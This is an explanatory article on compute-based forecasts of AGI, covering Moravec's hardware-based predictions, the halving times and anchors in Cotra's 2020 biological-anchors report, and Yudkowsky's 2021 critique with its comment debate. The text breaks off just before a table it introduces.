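# Algorithmic Efficiency Gains and Compute-Based Forecasts of AGI

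## How a compute-based forecast produces a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do more or less any intellectual work people can do. One way to forecast when it will arrive is to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a machine, and how many the richest project could pay for in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which that project could pay for enough operations.

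Most of the dispute over this method comes from two organisations. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, produced the best-known compute-based forecast in 2020, a draft report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra that based its estimates on biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the computation needed for AGI falls as knowledge grows, and that nobody can chart this decline.

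Compute-based forecasts measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Computing speed, which is easily confused with this total, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine running at 10^13 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the training compute of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same machine some 8,000 years.

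Numbers this large are easier to express in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. One OOM is about 3.3 doublings, a useful conversion because forecasters tend to quote trends as doubling times and gaps as powers of ten.

### Two curves and where they cross

The compute available in a given year is the training compute that the best-funded project can then afford. Call its present value A0 and suppose that it doubles every d years:

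A(t) = A0 · 2^(t/d)

The compute required is the training compute it would take to reach AGI with the methods known in that year. It falls over time, because researchers find better network designs and training recipes, and the same result then costs fewer operations. This is algorithmic progress. Its halving time, h, is the time in which the compute required for a fixed result drops by half:

R(t) = R0 · 2^(−t/h)

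On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, compute available is a straight line going up and compute required a straight line going down. They meet when A(t) = R(t), which means that 2^(t/d + t/h) = R0/A0. Taking logarithms to base two gives the date:

t = log2(R0/A0) / (1/d + 1/h)

The numerator is the present gap in doublings, and the denominator is the number of doublings by which the two trends together close it each year.

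The doubling time d depends on both prices and budgets, because a project can afford more computation when the price falls or its budget grows. The doublings per year from falling prices and growing budgets add up to 1/d. If the price of a FLOP halves every three years and budgets double every six, then 1/d = 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and available compute doubles every two years.

Now take a gap of 10^10, or 33.2 doublings, and keep d at two years. The crossing date depends heavily on what happens to the requirement:

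| Compute required | Years to the crossing | Closed by more compute | Closed by better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays fixed | 66 | 10 OOM | none |
| halves every 2.5 years | 37 | 5.6 OOM | 4.4 OOM |
| halves every 8 months | 17 | 2.5 OOM | 7.5 OOM |

The starting gap and the hardware trend are the same in every row, but the dates differ by as much as half a century. In the bottom row, the project that reaches AGI has only about 300 times the compute of today's largest project, and better methods close the rest of the gap.

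Some forecasters hold the compute requirement fixed and multiply physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. They call the product effective compute. This gives the same date as dividing the requirement by that gain. Cotra's report takes this approach. According to Epoch AI's summary, it estimates how much compute "transformative" AI (AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's) would take with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. It then counts algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and greater willingness to spend among the things that make that amount affordable.

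### Which inputs come from records

Anyone with data on past training runs, chip prices and budgets can estimate two of the four inputs, A0 and d. Those data don't establish whether the trend will last, yet the forecast depends on it continuing for the whole period. The 66-year answer requires 33 successive doublings of available compute.

There is no such record for R0, because nobody has yet trained the machine whose training compute it represents. The forecaster has to base the number on something else. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes between how much compute developers can afford, which has clear trends to extrapolate, and how much they need, which first requires a reference class. Cotra used the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible but can be converted into a compute estimate in very different ways.

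The halving time is partly measured and partly assumed. For a result that some model has already achieved, a researcher can train a newer method to the same score and compare the number of operations each used. A forecaster who uses the halving time measured this way as h in the formula has to assume that the compute required for AGI falls at the same rate as the compute required for another task, such as recognising photographs.

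A tenfold error in R0 adds or removes 3.3 doublings. That moves the crossing by 6.6 years if requirements stay fixed, by 3.7 years if they halve every 2.5 years, and by 1.7 years if they halve every eight months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to uncertainty about the brain. But the central values of Cotra's biological estimates run from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude moves the crossing by 86 years if requirements stay fixed and still by 22 years if they halve every eight months. An error in h also moves the crossing, as the table shows.

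### Moravec's forecast of 1988

The method is much older than the 2020 report. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) compared an estimate of the brain's computing speed with the long-term growth in computing power. He started with the retina because robot vision programs already did comparable work, detecting edges and motion. According to his later account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), matching the retina would take about 10^9 operations per second, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain.

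Moravec based the rising curve on library research into how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pen and paper through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese report on a new interview with him, describes the resulting chart, in which a steep line for computers crosses a flat line for the brain after about forty years.

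The flat line is the important feature, and it means that Moravec set h to infinity in the notation above. He also counted the operations per second needed to run a mind, whereas later forecasters count the total operations needed to train one.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, estimated that machine calculation improved a thousandfold every twenty years, which is a doubling every two. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the speed of a $10,000 workstation in the mid-1980s at about a million instructions per second. For a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second, speed would have to increase by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings. At Moravec's rate that takes about 46 years, which gives a date in the early 2030s. Moravec's own date was "about 2020 or 2030".

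Moravec had begun with a much earlier date. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), he thought computers were up to a million times too slow but believed the gap could close in ten years. His forecast moved later mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. Moravec recalled that the ten-year figure rested on an effort like the Apollo programme, with a few billion dollars for a single machine. When no such programme appeared, he forecast that supercomputers would close the gap in twenty years, and later based his forecast on machines that an ordinary researcher might own. Going from three billion dollars to ten thousand takes 18 doublings, or 36 years at his rate of one every two years. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose, from 10^12 to 10^13, but that accounts for only about seven years of the delay.

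### Did he predict AGI for 2010?

In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. The date has spread to *Timeline of AI timelines*, a public list of such predictions, which puts 2010 next to Moravec's name and cites Yudkowsky's essay.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced it to a passage about hardware in *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that, if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec was forecasting large effects from AI at something like "between 2010 and 2030", with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasts, skimmed the book and found predictions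 of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Moravec saw cheap hardware as a prerequisite that would allow serious research to start. Yudkowsky replied that the Moravec of 1998 may have been defending an updated version of the argument, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely.

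As a date for AGI, 2010 looks like a mistake, because the evidence from 1988 favours the later dates. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the book's opening, where Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", which means by 2038. The description of Moravec's book puts human equivalence within forty years. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, summed up the old forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years.

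Moravec's forecast was fairly accurate about when the hardware would arrive. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. No humanlike machine followed. Moravec could answer that nobody had offered the cluster to roboticists, and he had predicted that nobody would "waste" such a machine on imitating one person.

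Moravec also made a claim about AI, so the defence that he forecast only hardware goes too far. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, held that growth in computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. His journal paper of the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, opens with the claim that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. His main evidence was the field's long stagnation. He argued that AI programs ran on roughly 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general grew a hundred thousand times more powerful. In his account, machines started to read text and drive across the country once the hardware available to researchers began to double yearly. On this view, the hardware date roughly predicts the AI date, give or take some years of work.

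### The requirement as a constant

Moravec set out the model in its simplest form during an exchange of comments on that paper. He assumed that a workstation has 100 MIPS, that full human performance needs 10^8 MIPS, and that the cost of computing power halves every year. Closing the millionfold gap takes 20 doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. He then imagined dismissing all but ten of a thousand researchers and spending the savings on supercomputers, which would bring the hardware date forward to year 14. He did not believe this result, because he thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in that time. The model therefore assumes that researchers will learn enough by the time the hardware is ready, but what they learn does not change how much computation the machine needs.

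In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether Moravec's examples of progress that tracked hardware were representative. The examples were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power was the bottleneck there, and had worked instead on problems where they thought it was knowledge. If they were right, the examples were a biased sample. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme scenarios but maintained that computing power limited the pace of progress under the conditions of the time. Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, ended a list of technical doubts by asking how much algorithms matter. In his reply, Moravec defended his brain estimate and suggested that robots might do better with designs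 more specialised than neural nets, but he did not quantify the difference.

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had long held the opposite view. He thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec recalled. If McCarthy was right, a good enough theory would have made AGI possible on the computers of the 1970s, and no one could have predicted its date from a chart of computer prices.

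According to 虎嗅网, Moravec, now 77, said in the 2026 interview that AI was developing broadly as he had predicted. He admitted that he had wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed function by function, and had not foreseen how quickly neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, would pass for human in conversation.

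## 2020: The halving times in the biological-anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) replaced Moravec's constant compute requirement with one that falls over time. Most of the draft, which runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, concerns how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would take with 2020 methods. One section of the fourth part covers how that amount falls.

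She asked when a development project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would amount to TAI when run in many copies. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the answer can serve as a soft upper bound on when TAI arrives by any route, since training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach and researchers may find a cheaper one.

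### The compute required in a given year

The phrase "compute required in 2020" could refer to programs that already existed in 2020, or to the best program anyone could in principle have written that year, which might need very little compute. To resolve this ambiguity, Cotra defined the technical difficulty of a task in a given year as the compute it would take to train a model to do it with that year's architectures and algorithms, if researchers had about two to five years to try.

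Two to five years is long enough to adapt known methods to a new and enormous task, but too short to develop decades' worth of new ideas. For example, Cotra doubted that researchers starting in 2020 could, in that time, have designed a transformative network with only 750 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it would have less than a millionth as many parameters as the usual designs at the same computing speed. Researchers starting in 2050 might be able to design it, in which case the technical difficulty in 2050 would be lower. So she accepted from the outset that the requirement depends on what people know.

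Because the brain does not change, a forecaster who converted its computation directly into a training requirement would get the same figure in 1980 as in 2020, which would ignore forty years of research. Cotra therefore adjusted her biological figures for how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed to be. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, and she assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much.

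She chose the adjustment by judgement, based on comparisons between existing models and animals of similar computing power, and on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of the report's two technical advisers, into how human technology compares with nature's. Christiano had found that human technologies tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use and three to five worse in manufacturing cost.

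### Six anchors

Cotra called her hypotheses biological anchors. Each converts a different quantity in biology into a training requirement.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
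| Genome | Network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

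The lifetime figure starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. That is only ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from 2019, which Cotra put at 10^23 FLOP and about a million dollars. She raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because models learn from far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on ten thousand lifetimes of experience. She also cut down the low end of the distribution, arguing that some company would already have trained a transformative model if a few million dollars were enough, and this moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

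For the evolution estimate, she started with the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons appeared. She assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm, at 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight between them and involve more steps. Cotra assumed a network that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time it takes the network to process as much data as a person does in one second. From the ratio of computation to size in existing networks she inferred about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. She then used a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models, to estimate how much data a network of that size needs:

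training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants from the scaling law. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. With α at about 0.8, the network needs about 10^13 data points. H is 32 seconds in the middle of the short range, which makes the product 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra's median is about three times higher, probably because she combined whole distributions instead of central values.

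H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that learns to master new skills over several months may get one useful data point per attempt. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible and divided those nine orders of magnitude into three equal ranges. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but far fewer parameters.

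She assigned the weights partly by subtraction, and acknowledged that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She thought it 90% likely that evolution's compute or less would suffice with 2020 methods, and 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would, so she gave the evolution anchor the 10% difference. Of the 80 percentage points, she put 35 on the three anchors that require the least compute, 30 on the medium horizon, which she considered the most likely, and the remaining 15 on the long horizon.

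### A halving time and a floor for each anchor

All these medians apply to the methods of 2020. For later years, Cotra gave each anchor its own halving time and floor, below which the requirement would not fall this century.

| Anchor | Halving time | Room to improve | Median by 2100 | Years to the floor at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 10^26 FLOP | 23 |
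| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 20 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 20 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 10^34 FLOP | 27 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 10^36 FLOP | 33 |

The last column is calculated from the two columns before the median. For example, at 3.5 years per halving, a fall of two OOM takes 23 years. The short-horizon figures are slightly inconsistent, because a fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is only one and a half OOM. Epoch AI notes that Cotra's projection runs from 2025 to 2100. At a constant rate from 2025, every anchor would reach its floor between 2045 and 2058, and algorithmic progress would contribute nothing for the rest of the century. In her model, the requirement falls more slowly as it nears the floor, so it gets there later.

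Anchors that require more compute have more room to improve and mostly shorter halving times. Cotra assumed that more progress is possible on tasks of greater technical difficulty, which makes sense if a high requirement reflects waste. If training takes 10^41 FLOP, the methods of 2020 are no more efficient than natural selection, and there should be much to improve. There is less room if training takes 10^28 FLOP, because those methods are then already within four orders of magnitude of the compute a human brain uses from birth to adulthood.

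Still, the evolution anchor's floor of 10^36 FLOP is higher than the 2020 requirement under the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra favours. Anyone who accepts both the evolution anchor and its floor has to believe that, after eighty years of research, training would require more compute than the medium-horizon anchor requires in 2020.

### The evidence for the rates

Cotra's main evidence was a single study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her description of the study.

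Hernandez and Brown took six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, each among the best of its time. They trained each one only until it matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early deep network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, and recorded the FLOP this took. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which is about five and a half halvings in seven years. The curve through all six points gives a halving time of about 16 months.

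This is the right kind of measurement for a compute-based forecast, but it has six data points, all for one task, and its accuracy target never rose above the 2012 level.

Hernandez and Brown also reported a longer series from another field, mixed integer programming. This means finding the best solution to a problem, such as a delivery schedule, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time leading commercial software took to solve a standard set of such problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Over those 21 years, that compounds to a speedup of nearly 700,000 times, or almost six OOM.

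Six OOM in two decades is more improvement than Cotra allowed any of her anchors by 2100. The image classifiers improved by 1.6 OOM in seven years, while she allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors only about two OOM for the rest of the century. Her floors could still be right, since some fields may have more room for improvement than others. But neither series, as she reported it, levels off at a point that would suggest where to set the floors.

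The other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), the only other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress that Cotra knew of. She chose not to examine it in detail because Grace had written it largely before the deep-learning boom and mostly about other kinds of task, and because its results were hard to convert into the compute needed for a fixed task. She relied instead on Christiano, who knew the work and thought it consistent with a similar or slightly slower rate, a halving every 13 to 36 months.

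### Reasons for slower rates

The evidence therefore ranged from 13 to 36 months per halving, while Cotra assumed 24 to 42 months. Compounded over twenty years, a 16-month halving time cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 33,000, a two-year halving time by about 1,000, and a three-year halving time by about 100.

In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she gave two reasons for expecting slower progress on a transformative task. First, image classification and integer programming are narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks that large groups of researchers could optimize directly. Second, nobody had trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only through proxies, for instance if a technique that let image classifiers or language models train with less compute also worked for the larger task.

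The task might also consist of several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose each accounts for a third of the training compute. A discovery that halves the compute needed for vision then reduces the total by only a sixth, and the total halves only when researchers make progress on the other problems too.

Incentives can also be a reason to expect shorter halving times. In Cotra's forecast, the largest training run costs a billion dollars by 2025, and a developer spending that much on a general model has strong reasons to make general models cheaper to train. The developers of AlexNet's successors did not face such large training costs. Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" here. She expected many readers to change her assumptions, and some to prefer halving times shorter than the measured ones.

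She also wrote that she had done very little research on trends in algorithmic progress and had spent less time thinking about it than about any of the model's other main inputs. When she announced the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that the estimates were "very much in flux".

### Breakthroughs and shorter horizons

The halving times describe what Cotra called incremental and steady progress, which comes from repeated improvements to architectures and learning algorithms. She distinguished this from a breakthrough, which lowers the technical difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

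Cotra's model can account for such breakthroughs. It includes a probability that TAI would require more compute than any anchor predicts, and users can set one value for 2025 and another for 2100. A lower value for 2100 represents the chance that someone makes the discovery in between. In her own calculation, though, she described a cautious assumption that TAI does not arrive this century in the 10% of cases where the requirement with 2020 methods exceeds evolution's compute.

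Her distinction leaves a gap between the two kinds of progress. A discovery might, within a year or two, cut the compute needed for an already feasible training run by a factor of ten thousand. Because it would not make something impossible feasible, it would have to count as part of the steady decline, even though a halving every two years takes more than 25 years to produce the same reduction.

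Cotra pointed out another way knowledge could lower the requirement, which is that researchers can often shorten the effective horizon. They can pick tasks that naturally give quick feedback, train on human ratings instead of waiting for the outcome, or break a long task into short ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, even though a game lasts about twenty, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

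Cotra expected these tactics to require years of accumulated know-how, so she considered a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but hers kept the relative weights of the anchors fixed. The omission is large because going from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon median reduces the requirement by a factor of 3,000, three times the entire improvement she allowed the medium-horizon anchor by 2100.

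### From the requirement to a date

Cotra projected the available compute from two trends. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She based that limit on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. After that, the two trends together add 0.9 doublings of compute a year.

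With American output at about $21 trillion in 2020 and growing by 3% a year, spending reaches the limit in about 2042. After that, available compute grows by only 0.44 doublings a year, mostly because hardware gets cheaper. For the anchors that require more compute, requirements halve every two years, which is equivalent to 0.5 doublings a year. Algorithmic progress therefore closes the gap for these anchors faster than hardware and budgets combined, until requirements reach their floor.

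The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If that requirement halves every two years from 2025, a project can afford the training run in about 2045. If it stays at its 2020 level, the date moves to about 2066. Both dates ignore the gradual levelling off of the curves, but whether the requirement halves, the input Cotra had studied least, shifts the date by about twenty years.

Her full calculation repeats this for the whole distribution of requirements. Epoch AI reports the resulting probability that somebody can afford the training run as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. This is not quite the same as the probability that TAI arrives. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the early years, when regulation or another unforeseen bottleneck could hold developers back. She thought it was too pessimistic about the later years,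 because by then researchers would probably have found routes to TAI that don't depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled out at the median, which she rounded to 2050.

She also ran the model with more conservative and more aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities of TAI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones. The medians she considered plausible ranged from 2040 to 2080.

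## December 2021: Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky published his essay on 1 December 2021, more than a year after Cotra's draft began circulating. He wrote it as a play in which a character called Eliezer meets a series of forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to "OpenPhil" in 2020. Eliezer tells each of them that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation a brain performs or the amount evolution needed to produce one.

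Yudkowsky invented the OpenPhil character and wrote its lines. Where the character has to explain how well its model fits the past, the script has only a note that Eliezer cannot predict the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review of the dispute, calls the character hypothetical. In the comments under the essay, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often misdescribes the views of people whom Christiano could simply ask. The forecaster Matthew Barnett enjoyed the writing but felt the essay attacked a straw man. The character's lines are good evidence of the replies Yudkowsky expected, but much weaker evidence of what Cotra thought.

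### The curve nobody can draw

The argument starts from the same picture as the forecasts, with a rising line for available hardware and a falling line for required hardware. According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much hardware there is each year, how much researchers know each year about cognition and algorithms, and how much hardware AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. If K(t) stands for knowledge in year t, the compute required is R(K(t)), and AGI becomes affordable in the first year in which

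A(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Anyone can chart A(t), but nobody has a unit for K, let alone a graph of it, and nobody knows the function R that turns knowledge into a hardware requirement. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so the requirement should keep falling until it meets A(t). Yudkowsky is therefore confident that AGI will arrive eventually, but he would need to know both R and how K changes over time to predict the year.

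He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose somebody adds that it currently takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest person alive has 190. The ten-point gap would then close in fifteen years. The arithmetic is right and the law might be true, but the answer is worthless because somebody made up the 200. Yudkowsky doesn't think guessing the 200 in five different ways, or putting a wide range around it, would help.

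In his view, forecasters get their 200 from biology. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. People know a little about how the body turns food into nerve impulses and how chips use electricity, so they can see that the two processes have almost nothing in common. Yudkowsky argues that brains and AGI will differ just as much in how they use computation. He thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because nobody knows how either one uses it, and that this ignorance is no reason to expect the amounts to match.

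Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their compute totals directly from biology. Her three horizon anchors, which get most of the weight in her forecast, use the brain only to set the network's size and speed. For those anchors, the comparison with watts challenges one input, the assumption that a transformative model needs roughly as much computation per second as a brain.

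Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred successive steps while recognising something, and has to do everything else in parallel. A chip can perform a billion successive steps a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. He adds that the brain's signalling uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and he doubts that evolution did better with general intelligence, which is much newer than the neuron.

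The commenter Jacob Cannell disputed the energy figure. He argued that fast, reliable signalling takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, which would put neurons much closer to the physical limit. Another commenter, Adele Lopez, replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant. A third commenter gave the example of a pocket calculator. Each of its operations takes more energy than a nerve impulse, but it needs so few of them to multiply two four-digit numbers that it uses less energy than a person doing the same calculation. Even if Cannell is right about neurons, the brain might still use far more operations than the task requires.

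The essay's subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", and the play presents a series of people who each correct the previous one's choice of quantity. Moravec counts the operations needed to run a brain. An anonymous person on the Internet, in about 2006, counts the 10^43 operations that evolution used. OpenPhil counts the operations needed to train a network the size of a brain. These examples give little evidence of past failure, because Moravec's supposed date of 2010 is probably a misreading and the person on the Internet gave no date. The argument about the two missing functions doesn't depend on that evidence.

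### Three objections to a halving time

The OpenPhil character replies that growing knowledge is already included in its model, in which the compute required for AGI halves every two to three years. (Cotra's figures ranged from two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.) Yudkowsky responds with three claims that the dialogue does not clearly distinguish. In the formula R0 · 2^(−t/h), they concern the halving time h, the exponential curve, and the starting figure R0.

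Yudkowsky first responds with sarcasm, wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" allowed the model to arrive at a date thirty years away. He is alluding to the writer Charles Platt's saying that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. Barnett drew Platt's line through a collection of past forecasts and thought it fit fairly well for a half-serious law. According to Astral Codex Ten, a formal regression matched the law poorly until Barnett dropped all forecasts later than 2100, after which the median was 25 years ahead. Cotra lengthened the measured halving times by judgement, which pushed her date later, but nothing in her report suggests she was aiming for thirty years. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi commented that the essay's argument would be just as strong without the reference to Platt.

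Yudkowsky bases his claim that the halving time is too long on a remark about incentives. He describes AI researchers as economic agents who look for the cheapest and earliest route, and who are keener than any forecaster to find one. If he is right, measurements on the kind of model that might become AGI should show the compute required halving in well under two years. A measured halving time of three years or longer would be evidence against his claim. This claim is the easiest to accommodate, because the forecaster only has to enter a smaller h.

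Some readers doubted that this was what Yudkowsky meant. Kokotajlo thought he meant that progress would be faster than a halving every two and a half years. Shimi thought he meant nearly the opposite, that such a rate was too fast for most years and that progress came in bursts after a new method appeared. Kokotajlo then agreed that ordinary progress was probably slower than that and breakthroughs much faster. He still expected progress to be faster on average, though very hard to predict.

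If progress comes in bursts, no single halving time describes it. Yudkowsky makes this claim when he says that the builders of AGI will use a different method, which consumes computing power in a different way. He says they will not perform Cotra's ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a network with 300 trillion parameters "algorithmically faster than today". (Gradient descent trains a network by gradually adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors.)

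The distinction matters because a halving time only makes sense if the old method could also do the job with more compute. If the old method needs 100 times as much compute as the new one, that is 6.6 halvings, and a forecaster can calculate the halving time by dividing the years between the two methods by 6.6. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, however much compute it gets, the ratio has no finite value and the halving time can't be calculated. The ratio might also grow with the difficulty of the target, in which case a halving time measured on easy tasks would be wrong for hard ones.

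Yudkowsky's objection can be tested by giving older methods much more compute. It would be supported if older networks stalled, or fell further behind as the target rose. It would be undermined if they matched modern results with moderately more compute, and if the compute needed for a given result fell steadily through several changes of design. He reasonably adds that a smooth trend counts for much more if somebody picked it out beforehand, since anyone looking back can find a smooth one among a thousand possible trends.

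Yudkowsky also argues that the starting figure means little. He does not believe the estimates of 10^16 operations per second for a brain-equivalent network and 10^13 training updates, and he would not use them even as the middle of a wide distribution. He suggests that the first AGI may not have the properties these numbers describe, and that it might include a large component that isn't a neural network.

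This claim is hard to test before AGI exists, because the true compute requirement will be known only once a training run succeeds. A requirement far outside the range of the anchors would vindicate him, but one inside it would be only weak evidence against him. The biological quantities behind the anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, from 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime to 10^41 for evolution, and, as he points out, a forecaster who makes enough guesses may get one right by coincidence. More useful evidence could come earlier, from whether 2020-style models keep gaining general abilities as their training compute approaches the anchors.

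Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments what "the compute required with 2020 methods" meant. If those methods run into diminishing returns, AGI might take an astronomical amount. Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and she replied that she had not asked how much. Cotra's report defines the quantity, but the amount could still be far from the report's anchors. Kosoy's main doubt was whether a brain-sized network trained with current algorithms would perform like a brain.

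Kokotajlo thought the framework could work without biology. When he used it himself, he replaced the six anchors with his own probabilities for the number of operations AGI would require. Shimi replied that this did not solve the original problem, because the forecaster still needed evidence about that number, and Shimi saw none in the discussion.

Cotra's halving times answer the charge that she treated the compute requirement as fixed. Whether they answer anything more depends on which claim is true. If her rate of decline is too slow, the forecast needs a shorter halving time, and if progress comes in jumps, it needs a different curve. If the starting figure is meaningless, even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't help, because the forecaster would be applying it to an arbitrary number.

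### What the assumption implies about the past

When the OpenPhil character asks whether a different method shouldn't count as part of the halving, Yudkowsky has Eliezer apply the assumption to older methods. If compute requirements halve every h years, a method that is n years older needs 2^(n/h) times as much compute for the same result.

One case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It uses the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. On the halving assumption, pre-Transformer networks that use no technique newer than 2017 should match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. The other case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat a professional Go player in 2015. Reaching professional level with 2006 technology should take 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. In general, methods from before the deep-learning boom should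 reproduce any 2021 result with about fifty times the compute.

The multiples depend on the halving time, so the table shows them for different halving times. The last column uses the one that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers.

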